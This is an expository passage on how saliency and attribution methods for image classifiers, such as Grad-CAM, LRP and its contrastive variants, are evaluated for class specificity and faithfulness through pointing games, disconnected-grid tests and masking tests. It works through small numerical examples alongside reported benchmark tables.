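Suppose a classifier recognizes a forest by the total amount of green in the image. With four equally green pixels of value 2 and the score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, removing any pixel lowers the score by 2. Input×gradient and LRP-0 both produce the correct map, $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. This map has the maximum entropy of 2 bits and a Gini coefficient of 0, the worst possible scores for concentration, even though it contains no error. Min-max scaling is undefined for this map because it would divide zero by zero.

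Samek and colleagues prefer sparse heatmaps but acknowledge that "evidence for a class does not need to be localized". Overall image statistics can be enough to identify a class, and they add that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. A heatmap that highlighted only a small area of such a scene would leave out most of what the model used.

Klotz and colleagues give the example of an aerial image that is nearly all forest. Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records the change in confidence, marked the forest evenly and got a Gini score of 0.08. LRP marked a small area and got 0.47, and they call its map compact but misleading. But their square was 50 pixels wide in a 120-by-120 image, so it covered 17% of the image at a time and could hardly have produced a small spot. The model might also have relied on one distinctive patch of trees, in which case LRP's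 map was accurate.

In their test on an image with farmland, the model's confidence in "agricultural land" was still 0.98 after they removed the 10% of pixels ranked highest in the map, and 0.64 after they removed half of the pixels. The remaining fields were enough for the model to recognize the farmland, so its answer did not depend on any small region of this image.

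## Whether the map follows the class being explained

Measuring class specificity takes at least two maps, made from the same image for different classes, whereas concentration can be measured from one. If the maps for "dog" and "cat" are the same, they can't show why the classifier preferred one class over the other.

### Two classes on one photo

Selvaraju and colleagues couldn't tell apart the guided backpropagation maps for a boxer dog and a tiger cat in the same photo. They then took photos containing exactly two kinds of object, made a map for one kind in each photo, and asked crowd workers which of the two it depicted. The workers were right for 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps and 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the Guided Grad-CAM maps helped only a little.

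*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) correlates the map for the classifier's most likely class with the map for its least likely class, instead of using human judges. The correlation was close to zero or negative for Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation did worst, with almost identical maps for "cat" and "bed". The gradient fell between the two and did better than integrated gradients, probably because integrated gradients multiplies both maps by the same image.

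This test is easy for Grad-CAM to pass. A cat is likely to lower the "bed" score, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU then removes the cat from the "bed" map. This lowers the correlation even if the rest of the map is meaningless.

A blank map can also mislead when one measures the distance between two maps. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measures this distance for deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP-z+. For some images, the maps for the two classes were practically the same and the distance was zero. For the others, the class with a negative logit got an empty map, so the distance was large. Averaging over both groups would make the method look somewhat class-specific, although its highlighting never moved from one object to another.

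### The overlap between the top two classes

Williamson and colleagues use a harder comparison, between the classifier's first and second choices. They mark the top 5% of pixels in each map and compute the share of marked pixels that the two maps have in common. Two random selections would share about 5%. For each method and network, a one-sided Wilcoxon test then checks whether the median overlap is below 50%, which they count as class-specific. They drew 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those that it classified correctly. These are the p-values for ImageNet:

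| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 |
| Grad-CAM++ | < 0.0001 | 1 | 0.018 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. A p-value of 1 in a one-sided test on this many images means that the overlaps were mostly well above 50%. Williamson and colleagues describe the maps as "nearly identical", which is more than the test can show, but overlaps this large do mean that the maps can't have moved far. In a 224-pixel image, a round patch covering 5% of the area is about 57 pixels wide. Moving it by one cell of ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid, or 32 pixels, would reduce the overlap to about a third.

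They tested neither the plain gradient nor LRP, so the results apply only to Grad-CAM and its relatives.

It is also unclear how much correct maps for two classes should overlap. Most ImageNet photos show one main object, and the classifier's second choice is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog. If the network recognizes both breeds by the same muzzle, the two maps ought to overlap. Williamson and colleagues say that maps for similar classes should differ less, but they don't separate similar pairs from unrelated ones in their test.

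A pass can also be misleading. Score-CAM passed on ResNet-50, but its maps in the example images from that network were often identical or missing. An empty map for the second choice can make the overlap low without showing anything about that class.

The DenseNet results depend on the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues used the last convolution, which in DenseNet-201 produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier. When they switched to the normalization layer after it, which contains all 1,920, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. They conclude that the convolution's few active feature maps are highly class-specific. Even if they are, a Grad-CAM map based on less than 2% of the feature maps leaves out most of the evidence for either class.

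CASE is their own variant of Grad-CAM. It takes the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the target class with respect to the feature maps, averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it to get $\bar\gamma$, and removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the same direction:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

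Suppose there are two feature maps, one for floppy ears and one for fur. If the gradient is $(2, 1)$ for "dog" and $(0, 1)$ for the confused classes, the result is $(2, 0)$. The fur disappears from the map because it doesn't distinguish "dog" from those classes.

This made the maps more class-specific but not measurably more faithful than Grad-CAM's. Masking the top 5% of pixels lowered the predicted class's probability by these amounts on average:

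| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.113 |
| CASE | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0.205 | 0.116 |
| LayerCAM | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.125 |

None of the differences between CASE and Grad-CAM is statistically significant. LayerCAM failed the overlap test on VGG-19, but the pixels it found there mattered significantly more than those CASE found. This is possible because a feature that supports several classes, such as fur, can still be important to the score for "dog".

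### Why LRP needs a contrast

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tested LRP on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They applied the box rule for pixels to the first layer and LRP-z+ to the rest. For each image, they made one map for each of the top three classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. In photos with a zebra and an elephant, the zebra map and the elephant map each marked both animals.

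Gu and colleagues blame the ReLUs and max-pooling layers, which let the same neurons receive relevance whichever class is being explained. This can't be the full reason, because the amounts could still differ between classes, and the gradient passes through the same layers. The repeated averaging under LRP-z+ also contributes, by making the amounts converge. Sixt and colleagues count Gu and colleagues among several groups who noticed the problem and proposed remedies without finding this cause.

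The remedy is to start with negative relevance at the other classes. In contrastive LRP (CLRP), one computes the usual map $R$ for the target class and a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for everything that is not the target, and keeps the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

CLRP1 divides the target's score equally among the other classes to get $R_{\text{dual}}$. CLRP2 reverses the signs of the target's weights in the last layer, so it compares the evidence for the class with the evidence against it.

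Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object that CLRP1 penalizes a class that is visible in the photo no more than one that is absent. Their method, SGLRP, starts from the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to all the logits. With $S$ for logits, $P$ for probabilities and $N$ for the number of classes, the three methods start from these values:

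| Method | Target class $t$ | Each other class $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | $S_t$ | $0$ |
| CLRP1 | $S_t$ | $-S_t/(N-1)$ |
| SGLRP | $P_t(1-P_t)$ | $-P_t P_n$ |

For CLRP1 and SGLRP, the starting values add up to zero. Every SGLRP value contains the factor $P_t$, so it doesn't affect the map once the colours are rescaled. Apart from this factor, SGLRP penalises each class in proportion to its probability.

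Suppose four regions of a photo contribute to three logits as follows. The logits are 6 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and 1 for "plane", so "dog" has a probability of 73%.

| | Dog's face | Cat's face | Lawn | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to "dog" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Adds to "cat" | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Adds to "plane" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP map for "dog" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CLRP1 map for "dog" | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
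| SGLRP map for "dog", rescaled | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CLRP1 splits the penalty equally between "cat" and "plane", at −3 each, which removes only part of the lawn from the map. SGLRP puts 98% of the penalty on "cat" and removes the lawn completely.

Covering the lawn lowers the "dog" logit by 3, as much as covering the dog's face does. But covering the lawn lowers the probability of "dog" only to 67%, while covering the face lowers it to 12%. The LRP map therefore matches the effect on the logit, and the SGLRP map roughly matches the effect on the choice between dog and cat. A contrastive map does not necessarily show everything that raised the score.

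Another limitation in deep networks is that the contrastive map shows only the small difference left after averaging. LRP-z+ preserves the total relevance, and the contrastive total is zero, so the map would be empty if the averaging were complete. With the two-neuron matrix from the earlier convergence example, starting values of 1 and −1 shrink to about 0.002 and −0.002 after five layers. The heatmap's colour scale then displays these small values at full strength.

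### What the contrast improves

In the zebra photos, CLRP for "zebra" marked only the zebras, even when herds of both animals stood together. Gu and colleagues also compared the methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They replaced a 9 by 9 patch around each map's highest point with average colours and recorded the drop in the output for the correct class:

| Network | Random point | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | LRP | CLRP1 | CLRP2 |
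|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
| VGG-16 | 0.081 | 0.376 | 0.448 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 |

On VGG-16, CLRP was only slightly better than LRP and the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation was clearly the best, even though it hardly responds to the class. Since most of these photos have one main object, a method can do well here by finding whatever stands out.

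Gu and colleagues also compared maps for single neurons inside VGG-16, using eight neurons in the first dense layer that were active for a photo of a toyshop. LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight, while CLRP2 highlighted the lion for one, the gorilla for another and the panda for a third. When they covered the patch that CLRP2 had highlighted for a neuron, that neuron's activation usually dropped more than the others' did. The CLRP2 maps therefore showed real differences between the neurons that were missing from the LRP maps.

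Iwana and colleagues addressed the problem of the single main object by explaining each image's second most probable class. They covered patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels in VGG-16's input and recorded that class's probability. SGLRP produced the largest drop at every patch size, followed by CLRP. Guided Grad-CAM produced a smaller drop than both, although it had done slightly better than SGLRP on the correct class for patches of 5 by 5 pixels or more. With plain LRP and with random patches, the second class's probability rose.

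That increase is good evidence that LRP was marking the wrong object, since covering part of the main object weakens the leading class and so raises the runner-up's probability. The test favours SGLRP somewhat, because SGLRP is built from the derivative of the same probability that the test measures. Its lead might be smaller if the test measured the logit instead.

The contrast can also remove too much. SGLRP did poorly when the object filled the image, and when the object was a minor part of the scene, as with "chocolate sauce", where the penalties for other classes outweighed it. In a photo labelled "spider web", SGLRP removed the spider almost entirely. The spider may well have raised the "spider web" logit, but it would have raised the logits of the spider classes too, and readers can't tell from the map whether a region helps several classes or has no effect.

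### Four photos in a grid

Natural photos rarely contain two objects whose classes a network recognizes equally well, but composite images do. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) joined four photos into a 2 by 2 grid and tested whether the map for each class stayed in that class's cell. It used VGG-11 and ResNet-18 and did not test LRP. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the study to LRP and five more networks, and concentrated on VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

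They used only photos that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. The network's convolutional layers process the whole grid of 448 by 448 pixels, and its classifier is applied at each position and averaged to give one logit per class. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the map at pixel $p$, the localization score of cell $i$ is

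$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} A^+(p)}$$

In this test, called the grid pointing game, a map that lies entirely in the correct cell scores 1, and a map spread evenly over the grid scores 1/4, the chance level. Each method produced 2,000 maps, one for each of the four classes in each of the 500 grids.

At the input layer, LRP scored well, but every other backpropagation method did poorly. For the gradient, input×gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, positive values were nearly as common outside the correct cell as inside it.

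Grad-CAM also scored well, but it normally explains only the layers after the last convolution, which is an easier task. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the same three depths: the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. For the two later depths, they treated the preceding layers as preprocessing and computed the saliency map over the feature maps instead of the pixels.

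| Method | At the input | At the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | poor | poor |
| Input×gradient | poor | good, comparable to Grad-CAM |
| Integrated gradients | poor | good, comparable to Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | very poor | good |
| LRP (ε in dense layers, z+ in most convolutions) | good | good |

The difference between Grad-CAM and input×gradient thus came mostly from the layer at which each was computed. For ResNet-152, this follows from the formulas. Input×gradient at the last layer, summed over the channels, is the HiResCAM map, which matches Grad-CAM in networks with global average pooling. The plain gradient at that layer is the same at every position, so it can only score 1/4. VGG-19 has several dense layers, so the formulas don't guarantee the agreement found in the experiment.

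Grad-CAM at the input of VGG-19 had a median score below chance because it marked edges in all four cells. Across all seven networks, Grad-CAM scored poorly except near the last layer, while input×gradient improved steadily with depth. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong et al., 2020) also reports that Grad-CAM fails at every layer except the last convolutional one.

Every method also did badly on a few grids. To see what went wrong, Rao and colleagues sorted the maps by score and averaged those of similar rank. In the worst cases, input×gradient and Grad-CAM at the last layer marked other cells that resembled the target class, such as a second dog of a different breed. The network might use the second dog as evidence for the target breed, in which case a correct map would get a low score.

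### Smoothing the pixel maps

The score ignores negative values, which lowers it for noisy maps. Suppose the correct cell of an input×gradient map contains the values 3 and −1, and each of the other three cells contains 2 and −2. The positive values give a score of $3/(3+6) = 0.33$, barely above the chance level of 0.25. But averaging the values in each cell before dropping the negative ones gives a score of 1, because the other three cells average to zero.

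Rao and colleagues did something similar by blurring the maps with a Gaussian filter. On VGG-19, blurring greatly improved input×gradient and integrated gradients at the input. With a filter 257 pixels wide, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, although it explained the entire network. The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. With a filter 129 pixels wide, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78.

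This suggests that the pixel map already contained the class information, but it was hidden by positive and negative values that cancel over short distances. Apart from the contribution of biases, input×gradient values sum to the logit over the whole image. If each part of the output depends on only a small area of the image, local sums are also meaningful, as they were in the four-pixel network.

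Each photo in the grid is only 224 pixels wide, so after a 257-pixel filter is applied, the map can show which photo matters but not much about which part of the photo matters.

Blurring barely improved input×gradient maps for ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization was the cause, because it centres the values around zero. A feature's sign then no longer shows whether the feature is present, and part of the evidence moves into the biases, which input×gradient leaves out. They tested this on a VGG-19 with batch normalization, and blurring brought no systematic improvement there either. Blurring did improve integrated gradients on both kinds of network.

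### LRP's score depends on its rules

LRP's good result at the input seems to conflict with the zebra and elephant maps, because both experiments used LRP-z+ in the convolutional layers. The results probably differ because of the dense layers, where Gu and colleagues also used LRP-z+ but Rao and colleagues used LRP-ε, which keeps negative contributions. With LRP-ε, the relevance at the last feature maps is already positive in the right cell and mostly negative or small elsewhere. LRP-z+ then keeps those signs as it passes relevance down to the pixels. Each convolution moves relevance only a short distance, so much of it stays in its cell.

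To test the influence of the rule, Rao and colleagues replaced LRP-z+ in the convolutional layers with LRP-γ and varied γ from 0 to 0.25:

| Rule in the convolutional layers | Localization at the input |
|---|---|
| γ = 0, the same as LRP-ε | poor |
| γ = 0.001 or 0.01 | poor |
| γ = 0.25, a common setting | good |
| γ → ∞, the same as LRP-z+ | good |

LRP can thus rank among the worst methods or the best, depending on the value of γ. Their explanation is that a high γ suppresses negative contributions, so the signs found at the last layer are preserved down to the input. LRP's localization at the pixels would then come largely from the last layer, as Grad-CAM's does, so it isn't independent evidence that the fine detail below that layer is right. The map also leaves out the negative contributions inside the convolutional layers, which the network does use.

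### Disconnecting the other photos

In the grid pointing game, a map that marks the wrong cell may still be accurate, because that cell may have affected the network's score. Rao and colleagues ruled this out with a second test, DiFull, in which the other cells can't affect the score. Each photo goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so the logit for the top-left photo depends only on that photo. Any value a map assigns to another cell is an error, whatever the cell contains.

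They also put a different photo of the same class in the bottom-right corner. A method that marks everything resembling the class will mark both corners, but only one counts. They scored only these two corners, so they needed 1,000 grids for 2,000 maps.

Grad-CAM at the last layer marked both copies. Suppose one feature map has the value 4 in both corners and 0 elsewhere. The gradient for the top-left photo is 1 in its own cell and 0 in the other three, so the average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.25 and gives both corners the value 1, for a score of 0.5. Input×gradient multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives the corners 4 and 0, for a score of 1. Averaging the gradient causes Grad-CAM's error, and HiResCAM avoids it. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which also use one weight per feature map, marked both copies too, while LayerCAM, which weights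 each position separately, did not.

The result concerns faithfulness as well as location, because covering the bottom-right photo would not change the logit at all. The error arises only when a network treats positions differently. An ordinary ResNet averages its last feature maps over the whole image, so a second dog in the bottom-right photo would add to the "dog" logit, and Grad-CAM would be right to mark it. Rao and colleagues see a practical risk in models that learn to rely on one fixed part of the image.

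The gradient, input×gradient and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly in DiFull. This was nearly guaranteed, since the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is always zero. Blurring lowered their scores slightly because it spread some of the value across the borders between cells.

A milder version, DiPart, keeps a separate classifier for each cell but sends the whole grid through the convolutional layers together, so pixels just across a border can still have some influence. The results were similar, and outside the target cell the backpropagation methods gave value only to a narrow strip around it. Grad-CAM's error therefore does not depend on cutting every connection.

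LRP also did almost perfectly in DiFull, but unlike the gradient, it can be made to fail without changing the network's output. Rao and colleagues inserted an extra layer with two new neurons. Both add up the activations from the disconnected cells, and their contributions to the next layer cancel. If the real features contribute 6 to a neuron and the new ones contribute 94 and −94, the sum is still 6. LRP-z+ leaves out the −94, so it assigns 94% of the relevance to cells that have no influence. In their VGG-19 example, nearly all the relevance moved to the disconnected photos, though nobody would design a classifier this way for practical use.

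DiFull can't detect errors inside the target cell. A map with random values on that cell's photo and nothing on the other three would get a perfect score.

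## Masking tests on unmodified classifiers

Checking whether a saliency map ranks the pixels inside an object correctly requires changing those pixels and measuring the effect on the classifier's score. Masking tests do this on a trained classifier without retraining it on masked images. The tests differ in how much of the image they remove at a time, the order in which they remove it, and the metric they report. Each of these choices can change which saliency method performs best.

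### Agreement with an occlusion map

One can compute the rank correlation between a saliency map and an occlusion map, which records the drop in the class score as a patch slides across the image. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for 2,510 photos from PASCAL VOC 2007 and got these averages:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
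| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The comparison includes neither plain gradients nor standard LRP. Its closest method to LRP is c-MWP, a contrastive form of Excitation BP, which uses the z+ rule.

The Grad-CAM paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than all existing methods. Grad-CAM did agree with occlusion better than guided backpropagation did, but its correlation with occlusion was still weak, at 0.254. Most of the variation in how Grad-CAM ranked patches was unrelated to how occlusion ranked them.

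The result also depends on patch size. In the four-pixel network, blanking single pixels lowers the score by $(3.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$. The rank correlation of these drops is 1 with the LRP-0 map, $(4.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$, and 0 with the Grad-CAM map, $(4, 4, 1, 1)$. If the patch is two pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, the occlusion map becomes $(4, 4, 1, 1)$ and the correlations swap, to 1 for Grad-CAM and 0 for LRP-0. Large patches produce smooth occlusion maps, so part of Grad-CAM's advantage over guided backpropagation may arise only because its maps are smooth too.

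A related score, faithfulness correlation, removes many random sets of pixels $S$ and correlates the drop in the score with the total importance of the removed pixels:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow b})\Big)$$

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* reports it for Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of 90 models. These were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, each at ten stages of training on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes, with accuracies from 10% to 80%. The score showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures. (The paper's headline finding, that explanations of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny become more faithful with training, comes from other masking scores, which it reports only for a concept-based method called CRAFT.)

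So there is no evidence here that more accurate models get more faithful Grad-CAM maps. The result isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because random sets of scattered pixels in a large image all tend to contain about the same share of the map, which leaves little variation to correlate.

### Removing regions in order

Most masking tests use the map's ranking directly. They remove the most relevant region first, then the second, and so on, without restoring anything. This is the MoRF order (most relevant first). If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues summarize the curve by the area over it:

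$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. A higher AOPC means the classifier's score falls faster.

The four-pixel image is small enough to remove everything, one pixel at a time, with black as the baseline fill:

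| Map | Order of removal | Score after each step | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 5, 1.5, 1, 0, 0 | 3.5 |
| Grad-CAM, ties broken differently | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 3.3 |
| LRP-z+ | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3.6 |

Grad-CAM gets the same AOPC as LRP-0, even though it gives the top value to pixel 2, whose removal from the intact image raises the score. The test doesn't detect this error because it removes pixel 1 before pixel 2, and without pixel 1, pixel 2 only adds to the score.

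Pixels 1 and 2 are tied in the Grad-CAM map, so a program could also remove pixel 2 first. The AOPC would then be 2.7 or 2.5, depending on how the program breaks the tie between pixels 3 and 4. The average over all four possible orders is 3.0. Bilinear enlargement happens to break both ties and gives 3.3.

LRP-z+ gets the best score, and no order of the four pixels can beat it. But its map shows pixel 2 as evidence for the class, which is the wrong sign for the intact image.

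The LeRF test (least relevant first) reverses the order, so the score should stay high for as long as possible. Removing pixels in LRP-0's reversed order (2, 3, 4, 1) takes the score from 5 to 5.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 0. The average drop over the five values is 0.9, and lower is better. LRP-z+ gets 1.0, and Grad-CAM gets 1.3 if we reverse its first order in the table. LRP-0 therefore does better than LRP-z+ on this test, but worse when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The two maps disagree about pixel 2, and LRP-0 is right while pixel 1 is present, but LRP-z+ is right once pixel 1 is gone.

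### LRP's lead in 2015

Samek and colleagues used the MoRF test on 5,040 images from each of their three datasets. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, one after another, with uniform random noise, which altered 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to even out the effect of the noise. They always explained the class that the network had predicted. A network trained on ImageNet classified the object photos, and one trained on MIT Places classified both sets of scenes.

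LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second. The tests used LRP with the ε rule, with ε at 0.01 and 100, and with the αβ rule, with α = 2 and β = −1. The ε rule did slightly better than the αβ rule. The gradient map was at first better than a random order on MIT Places, but on SUN397 it was worse than random.

The same network classified both of those datasets, so the difference must come from the images. Samek and colleagues suggest that SUN397 photos lie outside the range of the network's training photos. The network's score may vary erratically on such photos, and the gradient measures that local variation, while LRP and deconvolution depend less on it. This explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it separately. The same problem could affect the masking test itself, because a photo with 100 squares of noise also lies outside that range.

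All the methods were closer to the random order on the scenes than on the objects. If evidence is spread over the whole picture, randomly chosen squares also contain some of it.

The result is good evidence that LRP ranked regions better than the gradient did in two convolutional networks of that period, when masked regions were filled in one particular way.

### Deletion and insertion

Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests in 2018, together with RISE, a method that builds a map from the scores of many randomly masked copies of an image. Deletion is a MoRF test that continues until the whole image is gone and reports the area under the curve of the class probability. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels in the same order. With $x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}$ and $x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}$ for the images after $k$ of $N$ pixels,

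$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank* that both scores depend only on the order in which the map ranks the pixels. The scores would be the same whether the map gave one pixel a thousand times the value of the next or barely more.

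If insertion and deletion use the same fill, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backwards, because an image with only the top $k$ pixels inserted is the same as an image with the other $N - k$ pixels deleted. For LRP-0 in the four-pixel network, the insertion curve runs 0, 4.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.

Deletion and insertion can conflict because deletion tests which pixels the classifier needs, while insertion tests which are enough. Suppose a photo consists of a dog's head, its body and a lawn. One network gives "dog" a score of 1 if either the head or the body is visible, and another does so only if both are.

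| Network | Order | Deletion curve | Insertion curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or body is enough | Head, body, lawn | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Head or body is enough | Head, lawn, body | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Needs both | Head, body, lawn | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Needs both | Head, lawn, body | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Ranking the lawn above the body is a mistake for both networks, but the insertion score doesn't reveal it in the first and the deletion score doesn't reveal it in the second. Many papers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. The difference reveals the mistake in either network but no longer shows which kind it was.

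### Convolutional networks again

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) contains a comparison that was missing for years, with the gradient, Grad-CAM and several LRP rules on the same networks and images. The test used 565 ImageNet photos, filled removed areas with the image's mean colour and recorded the logit instead of the probability. It masked each image in two ways. In the first, about 1% of the pixels went at each step, in the order of their individual values, and the score is the area under the first 20 points of the curve. In the second, whole patches of 39 by 39 pixels went, ranked by their total value, until nothing was left. Lower is better throughout:

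| Method | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, patches | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.96 | 6.47 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional block | 12.47 | 5.64 | 6.15 | 4.34 |
| LRP-ε | 8.17 | 5.49 | 4.91 | 4.28 |
| LRP-γ | 7.89 | 5.08 | 4.43 | 3.93 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 9.49 | 5.18 | 4.71 | 4.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.82 | 6.14 | 5.81 | 4.73 |

All three LRP rules outperform the gradient and Grad-CAM in every column, although LRP-ε's lead over Grad-CAM in the patch test is too small to mean much. The 2015 finding that LRP outperforms the gradient therefore also holds for newer networks and a different fill.

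LRP had some advantage because its ε and γ rules were tuned, while the gradient and Grad-CAM had no settings to tune. The experimenters tried 7 settings for the ε rule and 30 for the γ rule on 50 other photos and kept the ones with the best masking scores. The chosen γ was 0.1 in all layers for VGG-16. For ResNet-50 it was 0.5 in the convolutions, with the ε rule in the dense layer and the box rule at the pixels. But LRP also scored better than the gradient and Grad-CAM in the αβ row, which shows one fixed setting.

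The choice of LRP rule still matters a lot. For VGG-16, the best LRP-γ setting for locating objects was a composite with γ = 0.25 in the convolutions. In the pixel test it scored 10.07, much closer to the gradient's 10.96 than to the 7.89 of the setting in the table. In the patch test it scored 5.01, slightly better than the setting in the table.

On both networks, Grad-CAM does worse than the gradient when the test masks individual pixels and clearly better when it masks patches. The most likely reason is the shape of the masked area. One percent of a 224 × 224 image is about 500 pixels. Taken from the peak of a Grad-CAM map, these pixels form a single blob about 22 pixels wide, which leaves most of a large dog untouched. Taken from a gradient map, they are scattered over the dog, so masking them damages its texture everywhere and probably also adds noise.

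Results for KernelSHAP support this reading. KernelSHAP divides the image into about 80 segments, masks them in many combinations and estimates each segment's Shapley value, which it assigns to every pixel in the segment. On VGG-16 it does worse than the gradient in the pixel test and better in the patch test, as Grad-CAM does. KernelSHAP's values are themselves based on masking regions, so if it does worse than the raw gradient in the pixel test, that test must be measuring something besides the importance of regions.

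The 39-pixel patches favour coarse maps less than one might expect, because the test sums each map over every patch before ranking the patches. This study took absolute values before summing, so the positive and negative values in a signed LRP map did not cancel. This puts LRP-0, LRP-ε and the αβ rule at a disadvantage, because strong evidence against the class then counts towards removing a region early.

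### Maps that survive noise

An experiment with ResNet-18 supports the same conclusion for LRP, but it has a problem that is easy to miss. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) added random noise to 100 copies of an image and computed a map for each. They kept a pixel only if it was among the top K% in a large enough share of the copies. A statistical argument guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that this result won't change if the image changes by a small enough amount. They then set the surviving pixels to zero, starting with those for the smallest K, and plotted the classifier's confidence for 100 photos.

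With all methods applied at the input layer, LRP and RISE caused the steepest drop after the first step, and Grad-CAM caused the smallest. Grad-CAM's weak result is little evidence of how it performs in normal use, because hardly anyone applies it at the input. At the plotted settings, almost none of the plain gradient's pixels kept their status under the noise, whereas many of LRP's did. The test therefore probably deleted fewer pixels for the gradient, which would make its drop smaller even if those pixels were well chosen.

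At the last layer, most methods changed the prediction after a single step. These included the gradient and guided backpropagation, whose maps at this layer of ResNet-18 are nearly constant, regular grids. When four photos were tiled into one image, these maps located the right photo no better than chance. Anani and colleagues conclude that deleting such a pattern disrupts the classifier without removing any relevant region. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of a steep curve that isn't evidence for the map.

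### Vision transformers

For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* gives these scores, again with the mean colour as the fill:

| Method | Pixels | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 6.97 | 4.85 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 6.76 | 4.89 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.1 | 6.40 | 4.60 |
| AttnLRP | 6.12 | 4.44 |

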